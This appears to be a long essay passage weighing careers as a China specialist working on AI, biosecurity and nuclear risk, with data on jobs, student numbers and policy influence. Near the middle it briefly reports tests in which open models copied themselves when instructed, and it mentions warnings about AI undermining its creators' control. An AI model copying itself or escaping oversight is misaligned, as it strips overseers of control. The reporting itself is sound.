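These points are compatible with taking a degree in biology or machine learning, but they favor starting to study China before the degree is over. A student who takes Chinese classes alongside biology can drop the language later, and loses less by doing so than someone who has to start it at 30.

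### The odds of a large impact

A person might accept all this and still decide that other work would do more good. 80,000 Hours expects the median China specialist in AI to have little impact, because a large impact requires that the specialist has influence and good judgement, that AI is highly consequential, and that coordination is achievable but not automatic.

The charity gives no probabilities for these four conditions. As an illustration, if each had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold would be about 6%.

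The conditions probably affect one another. People with good judgement are more likely to rise to influential positions, which raises the combined chance. The two conditions about the world may make each other less likely. If AI proves very powerful, each country has more to gain from being ahead, and coordination gets harder. Or the danger may become so obvious that governments coordinate without much help from specialists. The table varies these links while keeping the overall chance of each condition at 50%, on the assumption that the personal conditions don't affect the conditions about the world.

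| Illustrative assumption | Chance that all four hold | How much better success must be than a job certain to do some good |
|---|---|---|
| No condition affects another | 6.25% | 16 times |
| Someone who reaches an influential position has an 80% chance of having good judgement | 10% | 10 times |
| If AI is highly consequential, coordination has only a 30% chance of being achievable but not automatic | 3.75% | 27 times |
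| Both of these links apply | 6% | 17 times |

Including both links leaves the result almost unchanged. If all four conditions always held or failed together, the chance would be 50%. The starting figures matter just as much. If a person has a 10% chance of reaching an influential position, and the other conditions stay at 50% and independent, the chance falls to 1.25%.

The last column shows how a small chance of success can justify the choice. In the first row, the career does more good on average than the safe job if success would be more than 16 times as valuable as that job. The median specialist achieves nothing in this model, however valuable the rare successes are. The model leaves out moderate successes and the possibility of doing harm.

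Specialists can reply that the safe job is the wrong comparison. As 80,000 Hours notes, careers in American AI policy also depend on being in the right place and having good judgement. They too would matter less if AI proved less important than people expect. Only the condition about coordination applies just to the China path. If a career in American AI policy needs only the other three conditions, each with a 50% chance, it succeeds 12.5% of the time. To match it, the China career has to do only twice as much good when it succeeds, rather than the 16 times needed to match the safe job.

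Having many people try this path reduces a movement's risk less than it would if their chances of success were independent, because they all depend on the same technology and the same two governments. The 2018 guide suggested that 30 or more people might reasonably try it. If each had an independent 6.25% chance, there would be an 86% chance that at least one had a large impact. But if AI disappoints or coordination proves impossible, all of them fail. If each of those outcomes has an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one person succeeds is only about 25%, and recruiting more people barely raises it. A movement that wants to spread its risk therefore needs some people in careers that don't depend on US–China coordination.

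### What a person gives up

Building China expertise has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative a person gives up. For this reason, the 2018 guide steers people with strong quantitative skills towards other work, either research or quantitative trading to earn money to donate. People with rounded skills who are good at getting things done might do better in grantmaking or running organisations. The guide describes China expertise as most attractive for people who are interested in the country and whose research skills are in the humanities.

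Someone who would make an excellent China specialist can still be right to choose other work. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in machine-learning research and six as a China specialist, while Ben would do three and five. Ana is better than Ben at both, but if she does the research and he specialises in China, they do 15 units of good between them, compared with nine the other way round.

It also matters who would otherwise do the job. Schneider (2026) discusses a "value-over-replacement" case for choosing one's own subject in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, a podcast guide for technically minded people. The term comes from baseball, where it means how much more a player adds than an easily found substitute. An able graduate adds little by taking a popular think-tank job from someone almost as good, but may add a lot by taking up a subject nobody else is studying. Within China work, this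 favours Chinese biosecurity, where Schneider found almost nobody, over general commentary on US–China relations.

Schneider accepts the case for China analysts and has arranged his own life around it. But he tells readers they should probably do other work if it would fulfil them, because jobs for China analysts are scarce and pay poorly.

The specialists' best answer is that how much someone gives up by specializing in China depends on their other options. A historian who reads Chinese but has no gift for mathematics isn't giving up a career in technical AI research or quantitative trading. A strong programmer gives up a great deal by leaving research to become a China analyst, but according to the 2018 guide, technical work can have a China focus too. A safety researcher who starts a joint project with a laboratory in Beijing keeps their main career and gives up only the time the project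 takes.

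## Whether experts or jobs are in short supply

Someone who makes China their main speciality depends on the market for China analysts, while a safety researcher who keeps a technical job does not. USCET and Schneider describe different problems in that market. USCET expects the United States to face a critical shortage of experts with first-hand experience of China within a decade, based on how few Americans now study there. Schneider describes graduates competing for a handful of badly paid posts because few employers will pay a 25-year-old to use what they learned in China.

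### The warning of a shortage

USCET is a non-profit in Washington that promotes education and exchange between the two countries. In autumn 2025 it formed a working group of eight people, chaired by Lampton. They included Mark Lambert, the State Department's China coordinator until January 2025, Dennis Wilder, a former White House and CIA official, and Jean Oi, a Stanford political scientist. By January 2026 the group had consulted over 50 organisations and individuals in both countries, including the FBI, two congressional committees, China's education ministry, universities, and companies such as 3M and Visa.

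Its forecast is based on the fall in the number of American students in China, from about 11,000 in 2019 to fewer than 2,000 a year. Postgraduates have become especially rare.

The US embassy in Beijing paid for the work, and several members have run China programmes at universities, so the group had reasons to favour more exchange. The student numbers come from a separate source and don't depend on the group's views. The forecast of a shortage is a judgement based on conversations. The group didn't estimate how many specialists will retire, how many posts are vacant or how many people apply for them.

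### How many Americans study in China

Most of the figures come from Open Doors, a yearly survey by the Institute of International Education. The number of US students studying in China peaked at nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, according to The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026). It had fallen by about a fifth before the pandemic. The table combines Open Doors' *OD China Fact Sheet 2025* (2026) and *OD Hong Kong Fact Sheet 2025* (2026) because the survey counts Hong Kong separately.

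| Academic year | Americans studying in China | Americans studying in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 | 1,859 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 2,314 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 543 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 32 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 120 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 259 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 485 |

Between 2018/19 and 2023/24 the number in China fell by 85%. Adding Hong Kong barely changes the result, which becomes 84%.

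The November 2026 edition covers 2024/25, but its headline findings don't include a figure for China. They show that Americans haven't lost interest in studying abroad. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) reports that 313,824 Americans studied abroad for credit that year, 5% more than the year before, with record numbers in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. About 26 Americans studied in Italy in 2023/24 for each one in China, working back from Italy's growth rate.

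Staff at the US embassy in Beijing got a lower number by contacting Chinese universities. Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* reports that Ambassador Nicholas Burns, before he left in January 2025, asked them to find out how many American students were in the country, and they counted 1,104.

The two methods would give different answers even if nobody made a mistake. Open Doors counts all the students who go abroad during a year and earn credit for their studies at their American college. If a Chinese university hosts three successive groups of 20 Americans for eight weeks each, the yearly total is 60, but at most 20 are there on any one day. The embassy's number is probably closer to a one-day count, which would make it lower. It may also include Americans taking whole degrees at Chinese universities, whom Open Doors leaves out.

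Chinese officials use a much larger number. In 2023 Xi Jinping set a target of bringing 50,000 young Americans to China, and in 2026 the state news agency Xinhua announced that China had reached it early. *Should young Americans study in China?* (2026) adds that Xi has now invited another 100,000 over five years. Most trips under the first target were introductory visits of one to three weeks, for school pupils as well as students, and USCET expects them to have no direct effect on the supply of experts in the short or medium term. Visits that short can't teach someone to read Chinese regulations, though they may persuade some visitors to learn the language.

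### Why so few go

Some of the causes lie in China. The authorities refuse visas to some scholars because of what they study, and Chinese universities have become more cautious about hosting Americans. Exit bans have kept a few foreigners from leaving. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts*, Rosie Levine, who runs USCET, and Rush Doshi note that the State Department lists two American academics as wrongfully detained after academic trips to China, but stress that the vast majority of students have no such trouble.

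American decisions have mattered at least as much for funding. The US government suspended the Fulbright programme in China in 2020. It has also stopped sending people to the mainland through the Boren Awards, the Critical Language Scholarship, a language programme for school pupils and the Peace Corps. These programmes paid for long stays, which build more expertise than short ones. USCET found that many students are reluctant to take Chinese government money instead.

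Funding within the United States has shrunk too. Levine and Doshi describe deep cuts at the Department of Education to university area studies centres and foreign language fellowships, a system dating from the 1950s. In August 2026 the University of North Carolina ended its study programme in China. Some states have passed laws so strict that public universities have cancelled trips and banned orders of books and datasets from China. Many students also fear that time in China will cost them a security clearance.

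Lower demand from students also plays a part. Analysts quoted in *What is Beijing thinking?* (Seth, 2026) blame both the cuts and weaker interest in learning Chinese. Josh Lipman, a public policy student at George Washington University, told a reporter for *Should young Americans study in China?* that he couldn't remember which China programmes his university had.

The working group made eight recommendations. It wants the US government to restore its funding for study in mainland China and add a new fellowship for serious scholars, to state publicly that the United States needs China expertise, and to explain how study in China affects security clearances. It asks universities to better prepare people travelling to China and to relax research-security rules for the humanities and social sciences. It also calls for support for American academic centres in China, regular talks between the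 two governments about education, and pressure on Chinese institutions to admit researchers.

Only the advice on security clearances directly concerns hiring. If the US government adopted all eight recommendations, more Americans would return home speaking good Chinese and knowing the country, but think tanks would have no more money to hire them.

### How many jobs there are for beginners

In 2022 Schneider estimated that think tanks and similar employers, including consultancies such as Eurasia Group, had about 25 full-time openings a year for China specialists under 26. Many asked for a master's degree, which is expensive and usually takes two years. Even then, most candidates had to intern for six months or longer before getting a full-time offer. Schneider based his estimate on experience and conversations, not a count of advertisements, but even if the true number were twice as high,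 there would be only about 50 openings a year nationwide.

In advice he published in ChinaTalk that year, Schneider wrote that interns earn $15–20 an hour, without health insurance. Six months of full-time work at that rate comes to $15,600–20,800 before tax, in one of America's more expensive cities. The first proper job pays a salary in the middle five figures. Schneider thought an equally able graduate could earn at least three times as much in technology, finance or consulting. He also wrote that a disproportionate number of people who stay in the field come from wealthy families.

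Junior posts are so rare partly because of how donors fund research. Companies usually budget for think-tank work a year at a time and give less than $250,000 per project. Foreign governments that pay for policy research in Washington, such as Norway's and Japan's, do much the same, and foundations also tend to make small, short grants. A director with one year of funding can't safely promise a graduate three years of work.

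More money might not solve this. A reviewer of Schneider's proposal, who had spent almost ten years at a leading Washington think tank, said that directors prefer to spend extra funds on senior scholars or research trips. Some directors wouldn't welcome money reserved for junior staff, because senior scholars see supervising them as a burden. The reviewer considered the Center for a New American Security the best at developing young researchers and also praised CSET.

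Cost is a weaker explanation. Suppose a donor wanted to double the number of openings from 25 to 50 a year. If each post lasted two years and cost $75,000 a year including benefits, the donor would have to support 50 extra people at a time, for $3.75 million a year. That is about 5% of the $70 million a year that Schneider guessed the world outside China spent on policy-relevant China research.

Newer evidence suggests that beginners still struggle to enter the field. In *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?*, Chen (2026) names a lack of career paths as one reason the supply of American specialists is shrinking. In February 2025, President Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which placed people with graduate degrees in federal jobs and which ChinaTalk had listed among the main ways into government. The same order required the US Institute of Peace,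 where Levine once worked on China, to cut its staff and activities to the legal minimum.

Yet some federal offices can't fill the China posts they have. Levine told The PIE News in April 2026 that "the government can't hire enough Americans with firsthand China experience". Agencies told USCET that good candidates worry about whether they are eligible for a security clearance, or about waiting longer for one because they have spent time in China. An able applicant may therefore find more openings in government than at think tanks, but needs another income during the background check.

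### Openings in AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear policy

Schneider's 25 openings cover China work of every kind, from trade to elite politics. Far fewer concern catastrophic risks. A field that isn't growing hires only to replace people who leave, so the number of openings per year is roughly the number of staff divided by the years they typically stay. If 30 people each stay five years, about six posts open each year.

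The headcounts in the table date from 2021 and 2022. The figure for AI coordination is 80,000 Hours' upper limit for the whole world, and the others are Schneider's guesses.

| Field | People | Openings a year if people stay five years | Openings a year if people stay ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination between China and the West | under 100 | under 20 | under 10 |
| Chinese technology, at American think tanks and research firms | 30 | 6 | 3 |
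| Chinese nuclear policy | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chinese biotechnology | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The first two rows overlap, and the openings include both senior and junior posts. A field that doubled in size over five years would create as many new posts as the third column shows, on top of the replacements. There has probably been some growth of this kind in AI, where interest in China has increased a great deal since 2021.

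In nuclear policy and biotechnology, a graduate could wait a year or two for a single suitable vacancy and then not get it. Few people work on these subjects, which is a good reason for another person to join them, but it also means that hardly anyone is hiring. 80,000 Hours advises people to join a general biosecurity organisation and apply their knowledge of China there. That makes sense when specialist jobs are so scarce, and the same approach makes sense in arms control. A donor could improve job prospects in either field by paying for three or four posts.

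### Europe and the UK

USCET's and Schneider's figures describe the American market. Schneider thinks Germany and the United Kingdom have even fewer analysts, but a British graduate can't tell from that alone whether work is available. Employers may be unable to find analysts, or they may have created few posts. The German government's money for China competence goes to universities, and training more students won't create jobs for them in ministries or think tanks.

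Europeans can't count on the larger American job market either. According to ChinaTalk, foreigners will find it nearly impossible to get a policy employer in Washington to sponsor a visa. Foreign graduates of American universities can usually work for one year without sponsorship, or three if they studied a scientific or technical subject. Schneider doubted that even three years on an entry-level salary would repay the cost of a master's degree without a scholarship.

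The programme closures cut off fewer routes to China for Europeans than for Americans, because most of those programmes were for Americans. The tighter limits on research inside China still affect the topics Europeans can study there.

### Is the shortage only at the top?

The two accounts could both be true if employers need senior experts but have too little money to train juniors. The reviewer's description of think-tank budgets and the former CIA analyst's complaint that the agencies couldn't train people fast enough both support this explanation. But it implies that someone who gets through the first few years will have many jobs to choose from, and the evidence for that is poor.

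Schneider counted about 15 senior fellows and two dozen research assistants working on China at Washington's most influential think tanks. If assistants stay for two years and fellows for 15, about 12 assistant posts and one fellow post open each year. If the number of posts doesn't grow, about one assistant in 12 could become a senior fellow at these institutions. The rest would have to move to government, universities, companies or another subject. Senior fellows earned $150,000–250,000 in 2022, but few people reached that level.

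Schneider also warned in ChinaTalk that even people with proven expertise in Chinese technology, a fashionable subject, would find it hard to get work. A lack of training posts alone would not easily explain this.

A better explanation is that a country can need more China experts than anyone will pay for. Research that helps prevent a war or make AI safer benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Economists call such research a public good, and markets supply too little of it. Schneider describes research on China as a public good and concludes that the federal government is the natural source of long-term funding. A country can therefore have too few experts even when some of them are unemployed. In an ordinary labour market, employers short of engineers raise wages until more people train, but a think tank can't do that unless a donor pays.

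The federal government is a partial exception because it has funded posts but turns away or loses some of the people who could fill them. Quicker clearances would ease the shortage there. Think tanks need longer grants, and the smallest fields need someone to create posts.

The time it takes to train people makes all this worse. In a February 1977 memo, Michel Oksenberg, a China expert on the National Security Council staff, asked his boss how the government could ensure it would have 25 to 35 first-rate intelligence analysts on China, aged 40 to 55, within 15 to 20 years. Mattis, the former intelligence professional, recounted this in 2015 and added that, 35 years after the memo, a senior academic was still complaining that universities hadn't trained enough analysts of China's military. Officials have readily agreed that the country will need experts in 20 years but have struggled to pay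 for beginners now.

The memo is also a reason to treat new forecasts of a shortage with some caution. People have been making such forecasts for nearly half a century, and the number of American specialists has grown enormously since 1977. Still, the current fall in the number of Americans studying in China is unusual. Only 3,543 studied there in the four academic years from 2019/20 to 2022/23, compared with the roughly 46,600 who would have done so at the 2018/19 rate.

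### Starting now

Those missing students would now mostly be in their mid or late twenties. Someone who is 20 today and spends a long time in China will later face unusually little competition from slightly older Americans who did the same. That helps with jobs where experience of the mainland matters. For jobs where good Chinese is enough, they will also compete with people who grew up speaking it and the growing number who learned it in Taiwan.

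Competition for junior posts may already have eased, because fewer Americans now study in China. If one in 20 of those who studied there in 2018/19 had later applied for Schneider's 25 openings, there would have been about 23 applicants per opening. The same share of the 2023/24 group would give between three and four per opening. The one-in-20 share is hypothetical, and the number of openings may have fallen since 2022, so this shows only how much the decline in study could matter.

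The advantage also takes a long time to arrive. A student who starts now might become a senior specialist around 2040, when many of today's experts will have retired. That timing could suit someone who wants to work on relations between nuclear powers. But the most important decisions about AI may come much sooner, in which case a shortage of experts in 2040 is a poor reason to start a career focused on AI.

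People who already have a profession are in a better position. A biosecurity researcher who learns Chinese doesn't have to win one of the 25 openings or live on an intern's pay, and can start using it in their current job. This career is hardest for new graduates without savings. They should apply to government as well as think tanks, and ask employers how long the grant funding the post will last and what the last few people who held it went on to do.

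## Whether knowing China better changes decisions about catastrophic risks

A China specialist reduces risk only if their findings change a decision and that decision reduces the danger. Schneider offered only rough odds for these steps when he asked donors to fund more research. A handful of documented cases give a better idea of when each step succeeds or fails.

### The $70 billion figure

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017. She expected spending to reach at least $70 billion by 2020, according to *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The number spread through Washington and, MIT Technology Review reported, added to fears that the United States was losing an AI arms race.

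The Air Force never published its method. Jamieson had spoken of total spending, without saying that the money was public or that it paid for research, but commentators often treated the figure as the Chinese government's research budget. In 2019 an opinion article in The Hill compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in a year, which meant comparing a whole country's spending with one department's research spending.

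*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) estimates how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research in 2018. China publishes no AI budget, so Acharya and Arnold, who worked at the Georgetown think tank CSET, took the finance ministry's figures for all research and estimated the share that concerned AI.

For basic research, Acharya and Arnold searched grants from China's largest funder of such work for terms like "machine learning". The matching grants made up 3.1% of the money. Under the funder's own categories, AI alone received 1.2%, and AI and automation together received 3.2%. For applied research, they went through 40 calls for proposals, which described 594 projects. The 22 projects that clearly involved AI made up 3% of the funding. A looser standard that also included robotics and anything "smart" raised the count to 85 projects and the share to 13%.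 They lowered the 13% figure to 10% because many of the extra projects were mostly hardware.

The military part of the estimate is close to guesswork. The ministry's total included 308.8 billion yuan that it didn't explain. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this could be military, that 60% of it went to research, and that AI's share of that research was about the same as in civilian work.

| Type of research | Budget in 2018 (billion yuan) | Share for AI | AI spending (billion dollars) |
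|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 1.6–5.4 |
| Military | up to 185 | 1–10% | 0.3–2.7 |
| Total | | | 2.0–8.4 |

CSET calls the certainty of its total "very low" and asks readers to rely only on the order of magnitude. That is enough to rule out $70 billion of public research, since the ministry reported only $63.3 billion for civilian research on all subjects combined. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), at a federally funded research institute, estimated $138 million for comparable programmes, compared with $211–452 million using CSET's method.

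Knowing how Chinese institutions work helped most with state-backed venture capital funds, known as "guidance funds". Acharya and Arnold found 48 that might invest in AI, with announced targets of $628 billion. But such funds had typically raised at most a third of their targets, spent the money over years, and put most of it into other technologies. Even on generous assumptions, that left $2–8 billion for AI businesses in 2018, little of it for research, so taking the announcements at face value would have overstated the amount by a factor of more than 75.

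It is harder to find people who changed their minds. Neither Jamieson nor the Air Force appears to have withdrawn the figure. MIT Technology Review publicised the new estimate, then had to correct its article because it had been too confident about military spending. In a 2020 briefing on AI and national security, the Congressional Research Service left out the $70 billion figure and warned Congress that no credible public information existed on China's military AI funding, but its analysts may never have believed the figure.

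The claim that China spends more also survived in another form. In 2023 Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, told lawmakers that China's military put 1–2% of its budget into AI and the Pentagon only 0.1–0.2% (Defense One, 2023). He may have been partly right, since a 2021 CSET study of over 18,300 Chinese military contracts had estimated that China's military spent $1.6–2.7 billion a year on AI, possibly as much as the American military or more (South China Morning Post). Better research had corrected one exaggeration, but it also gave people a sounder reason to worry.

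### From research to policy

The evidence that CSET changed decisions comes mostly from CSET and its admirers. Congressional staff told Schneider that its work had inspired two bills, one on American technology leadership and one on translating foreign documents. Helen Toner, CSET's interim director, says in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that her colleagues worked closely with the Biden administration on controls on American investment abroad, asking officials how they would apply the controls and whether they had the information to do so. She thinks specialists inside government respond to facts much more than the public debate suggests.

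Some of the influence came through people such as Jason Matheny, who ran CSET, then held a senior technology post in the Biden administration, and then became head of RAND. Schneider estimated that Matheny could redirect $500 million of research a year at RAND.

This is decent evidence that good research on China reaches people who make decisions. It is much weaker evidence that the research reduces catastrophic risk. Investment controls might slow the Chinese military's use of AI, or they might convince Beijing that cooperating on safety is pointless. A bill may also never become law, and running a control better helps only if the control was a good idea.

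### Whether China is racing to build AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, checked the commission's 793-page report for evidence and found that its few mentions of AGI all came in the passages urging the United States to race. Lovely also examined the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which officials and journalists often cite for its goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan's ambitions are those of an ordinary industrial policy. It describes a centre of innovation with an AI industry worth 1 trillion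 yuan, only a little above commercial forecasts for the Chinese market, and calls for AI laws and ethical norms.

Lovely says the commission gave no evidence that China is racing, but doesn't claim that it isn't. A plan from 2017 can't establish what the government wanted by 2024, and some Chinese companies aim for AGI, including DeepSeek, which uses the term in its job titles.

Lovely isn't a China specialist and worked from an English translation of the plan. Specialists had made that translation seven years earlier, and anyone in Washington could have read it. The commission therefore had access to accurate information but made its recommendation anyway. Reuters reported Helberg's claim without challenging it, and reached far more readers than Lovely did.

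### What officials read

A survey of former officials gives some idea of what information does reach them. For *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) looked for senior national security officials who had served under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush. They found contact details for 915, asked them how important various sources were for doing their jobs, and got usable answers from 234.

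| Source of information | Officials who called it very important |
|---|---|
| Classified government reports | 66% |
| Newspapers | 64% |
| Professional journals | 24% |
| Blogs and news sites | 22% |
| Academic books and articles | 18% |
| Television and radio | 10% |

Schneider finds the near tie at the top encouraging because reporters get much of their material from academics and think-tank researchers. The survey didn't trace where newspapers got their information, so this link is his inference. Still, it fits with officials' answers about using social science. Only 13% said its arguments applied directly to their work, while 69% said they provided intellectual background.

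Two-thirds of the officials called area studies (the study of one region's language, history and politics) very useful, compared with 18% for quantitative analysis and 4% for formal mathematical models. In their main article, Avey and Desch (2014) stressed that jargon and technique put policymakers off. When asked for an example of useful research, one official named the China scholars Ezra Vogel and Harry Harding, among others.

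These answers favour a specialist who writes plainly and talks to journalists over one who publishes only in academic journals. But they are old, and they reflect what officials remember valuing across all regions and subjects, which nobody checked against actual decisions. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that also included trade and development officials and let each pick up to three main sources on international affairs. The most common choices were internet news (48%), printed newspapers (43%) and professional contacts (36%), while 20% chose academic work. Only 8% of the officials contacted replied.

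### How well area specialists forecast

Officials may value specialists more than their predictions deserve. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades testing experts' forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically estimated how likely something was to stay the same, rise or fall. Tetlock compared specialists' forecasts about their own region with those of experts in other subjects, who knew the region mainly from reading the news.

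The specialists did hardly any better. Both groups forecast more accurately than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but less accurately than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past. The experts' style of thinking mattered more than the subject they specialized in. Those who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves, and were especially poor at long-range forecasts in their own field.

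This makes it harder to be useful by predicting what Xi Jinping will do. In the 2022 survey, the median official put the chance of a US–China war within ten years at 30–39%. Stephen Clare, who corrected Schneider's odds, put the chance of a serious war by 2050 at 10–20%. The gap is large, though the survey didn't define "war" and the officials may have had smaller clashes in mind. If a China specialist tried to correct the officials' views, Tetlock's evidence suggests that the specialist's own estimate would deserve little more trust than a careful generalist's.

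But forecasting is only part of the work. Acharya and Arnold measured something that had already happened, and general reading could not have produced their result. Tetlock's well-read outsiders also depended on reporters and scholars who knew the region. He tested how much expertise improved each person's forecasts, not how much everyone would lose if nobody read Chinese government documents. A newcomer will probably add more by finding and explaining facts than by joining the many people who already estimate the odds of an invasion of Taiwan.

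### Concordia AI and the scientists' dialogues

Other specialists try to influence decisions through direct contact between the two countries. Brian Tse, who co-wrote the 2018 guide, later founded Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. Its staff publish English reports on Chinese safety research and policy, run safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and advise Chinese developers.

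In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the most severe AI risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed a red line. Running these tests and publishing the results is a change in conduct. But the laboratory helped write the thresholds it applied, and nobody can say how much of this testing it would have done without Concordia AI.

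The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises them with local partners. Participants first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, they agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Nine months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had copied themselves in tests when told to. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The researchers had given the models the tools to do it, so this wasn't an escape. The scientists who signed in Beijing had no authority over Meta or Alibaba, and both companies went on releasing open models.

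The dialogue met in Shanghai in July 2025. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The signatories warned about systems that undermine their creators' control, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes. They also asked developers to carry out safety checks and let outsiders test their models before release, and asked governments to agree on red lines that they can verify and to fund research into systems that are safe by design.

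Leading Chinese and Western scientists have signed the same description of the danger. The Chinese government also acknowledged the danger in its 2025 governance framework. The dialogues may have contributed to that, but Chinese officials could have reached the same view from the research literature or their own advisers.

### Official talks on AI

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Delegations met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

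The two governments did reach one substantive agreement on AI in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same meeting Xi reportedly described AI as a global challenge, as Lovely notes. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University had discussed AI and nuclear command for years in unofficial talks, which may have helped make the agreement possible. It was also an easy promise to make, because neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and neither accepted any means of verification.

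Under the second Trump administration, progress resumed in autumn 2026 with plans for a formal dialogue and an emergency channel. Such a channel is useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A China specialist could help before an incident by working out which Chinese official would have both the authority and the permission to answer.

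The two sides also have to agree on what to discuss. People in AI safety often ask Toner why the two countries don't discuss how to avoid a race to superintelligence. She answers that there is "no agreement on what the problem is". At one discussion she attended, even the Chinese organisers disagreed among themselves about whether to cover only superintelligence or also broader questions of development.

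### Fifteen years of nuclear talks

The record is longer for nuclear weapons. In 2004 American and Chinese experts began a semi-official dialogue on the subject, in which serving officials and military officers took part in a private capacity. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for nearly all of it, according to Pacific Forum (2024), the Hawaii think tank that ran most of the meetings.

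The early rounds of the US-China nuclear dialogues went badly. Santoro (2022), in *US China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, recalls that participants drifted to current events and that the Chinese side mostly recited prepared points. Over time the Americans learned which complaints recurred, such as the charge that missile defence was part of a search for "absolute security". Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* explains that Chinese experts worry about this because they fear that an America unwilling to accept China's ability to retaliate might be thinking of striking first.

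Experts from both countries also wrote a glossary of 1,000 nuclear terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that they couldn't agree on the difference between "limited" and "minimal" deterrence, which are quite different policies. China's missile forces had no part in the work, so the agreed terms didn't always match the ones in Chinese military texts. Gregory Kulacki wrote in *Chickens Talking With Ducks* that after more than a decade of discussion the two countries were still stuck on the first item, China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. American planners discounted the promise, and their Chinese counterparts resented that.

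The agency spent about $5 million over 15 years, then stopped in 2019. CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, says the agency stopped because fewer Chinese participants were coming and American officials were frustrated that China still wouldn't agree to official talks. The governments finally held official arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the next July over American arms sales to Taiwan. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal rose from the low 200s in 2020 to over 600 warheads in 2024.

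The dialogue failed to restrain anything, judging by conduct, but it may still have been worth the money. In Schneider and Prasad's model, cutting the chance of war by 0.01 percentage points saves about 53,000 expected life-years, which would cost less than $100 each. Nobody could detect an effect that small, so nobody can confirm or refute the argument, and participants in such talks have to accept that they will never know whether they helped.

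### A code of conduct for biologists

Scientists made more progress on biosecurity, at least in producing written guidelines. At meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, China had proposed a model code of conduct for biologists. Tianjin University's biosafety centre then worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, to turn the proposal into guidelines that scientists elsewhere would support. Researchers from about 20 countries helped finish the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2021. Under the ten guidelines, scientists and their institutions should assess the risks of research throughout its course, train staff, and watch for misuse.

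It helped that this subject didn't require anyone to reveal secrets, and that a Chinese university with good links to its government could take the lead. A foreign partner who understood those links could see that the proposal had official support and wasn't just one professor's project.

But the treaty's members ended their 2022 review conference without endorsing the guidelines, which remain voluntary. To show that the guidelines changed conduct, someone would have to find laboratories that adopted them and then refused or redesigned an experiment as a result. A biosecurity specialist who reads Chinese could look for them, at least among laboratories in China that publish their rules.

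### How the work can do harm

Research on China can contribute to an arms race even when the researcher wants to prevent one. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Lovely points out that the Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens, but by then the claim had helped to justify a large build-up. Accurate findings can have a similar effect if, for example, a lobbyist quotes CSET's estimate of Chinese military spending without its uncertainty.

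Researchers can reply that if they stay silent, people will rely on worse sources. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Quacks and Clucks*, Kulacki traced a false claim about Chinese nuclear weapons to an anonymous online persona and complained that without credible information "nonsense fills the void". That is a good reason to publish, and researchers can limit misuse by putting the American figure beside the Chinese one and stating their confidence in the summary, where hurried readers will see it.

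80,000 Hours also warns that one person's mistake, such as a clumsy approach to a ministry that makes officials suspicious of all foreign safety groups, can harm everyone in the field. If ten people each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that such a step is wise, and they judge independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will take it. With 30 people, the chance is 79%. The charity therefore advises people to build a network, consult it, and hold back from acting alone even when they feel sure. Under this rule, the most cautious member of a group can block good ideas, so it suits steps that are hard to reverse better than ordinary research.

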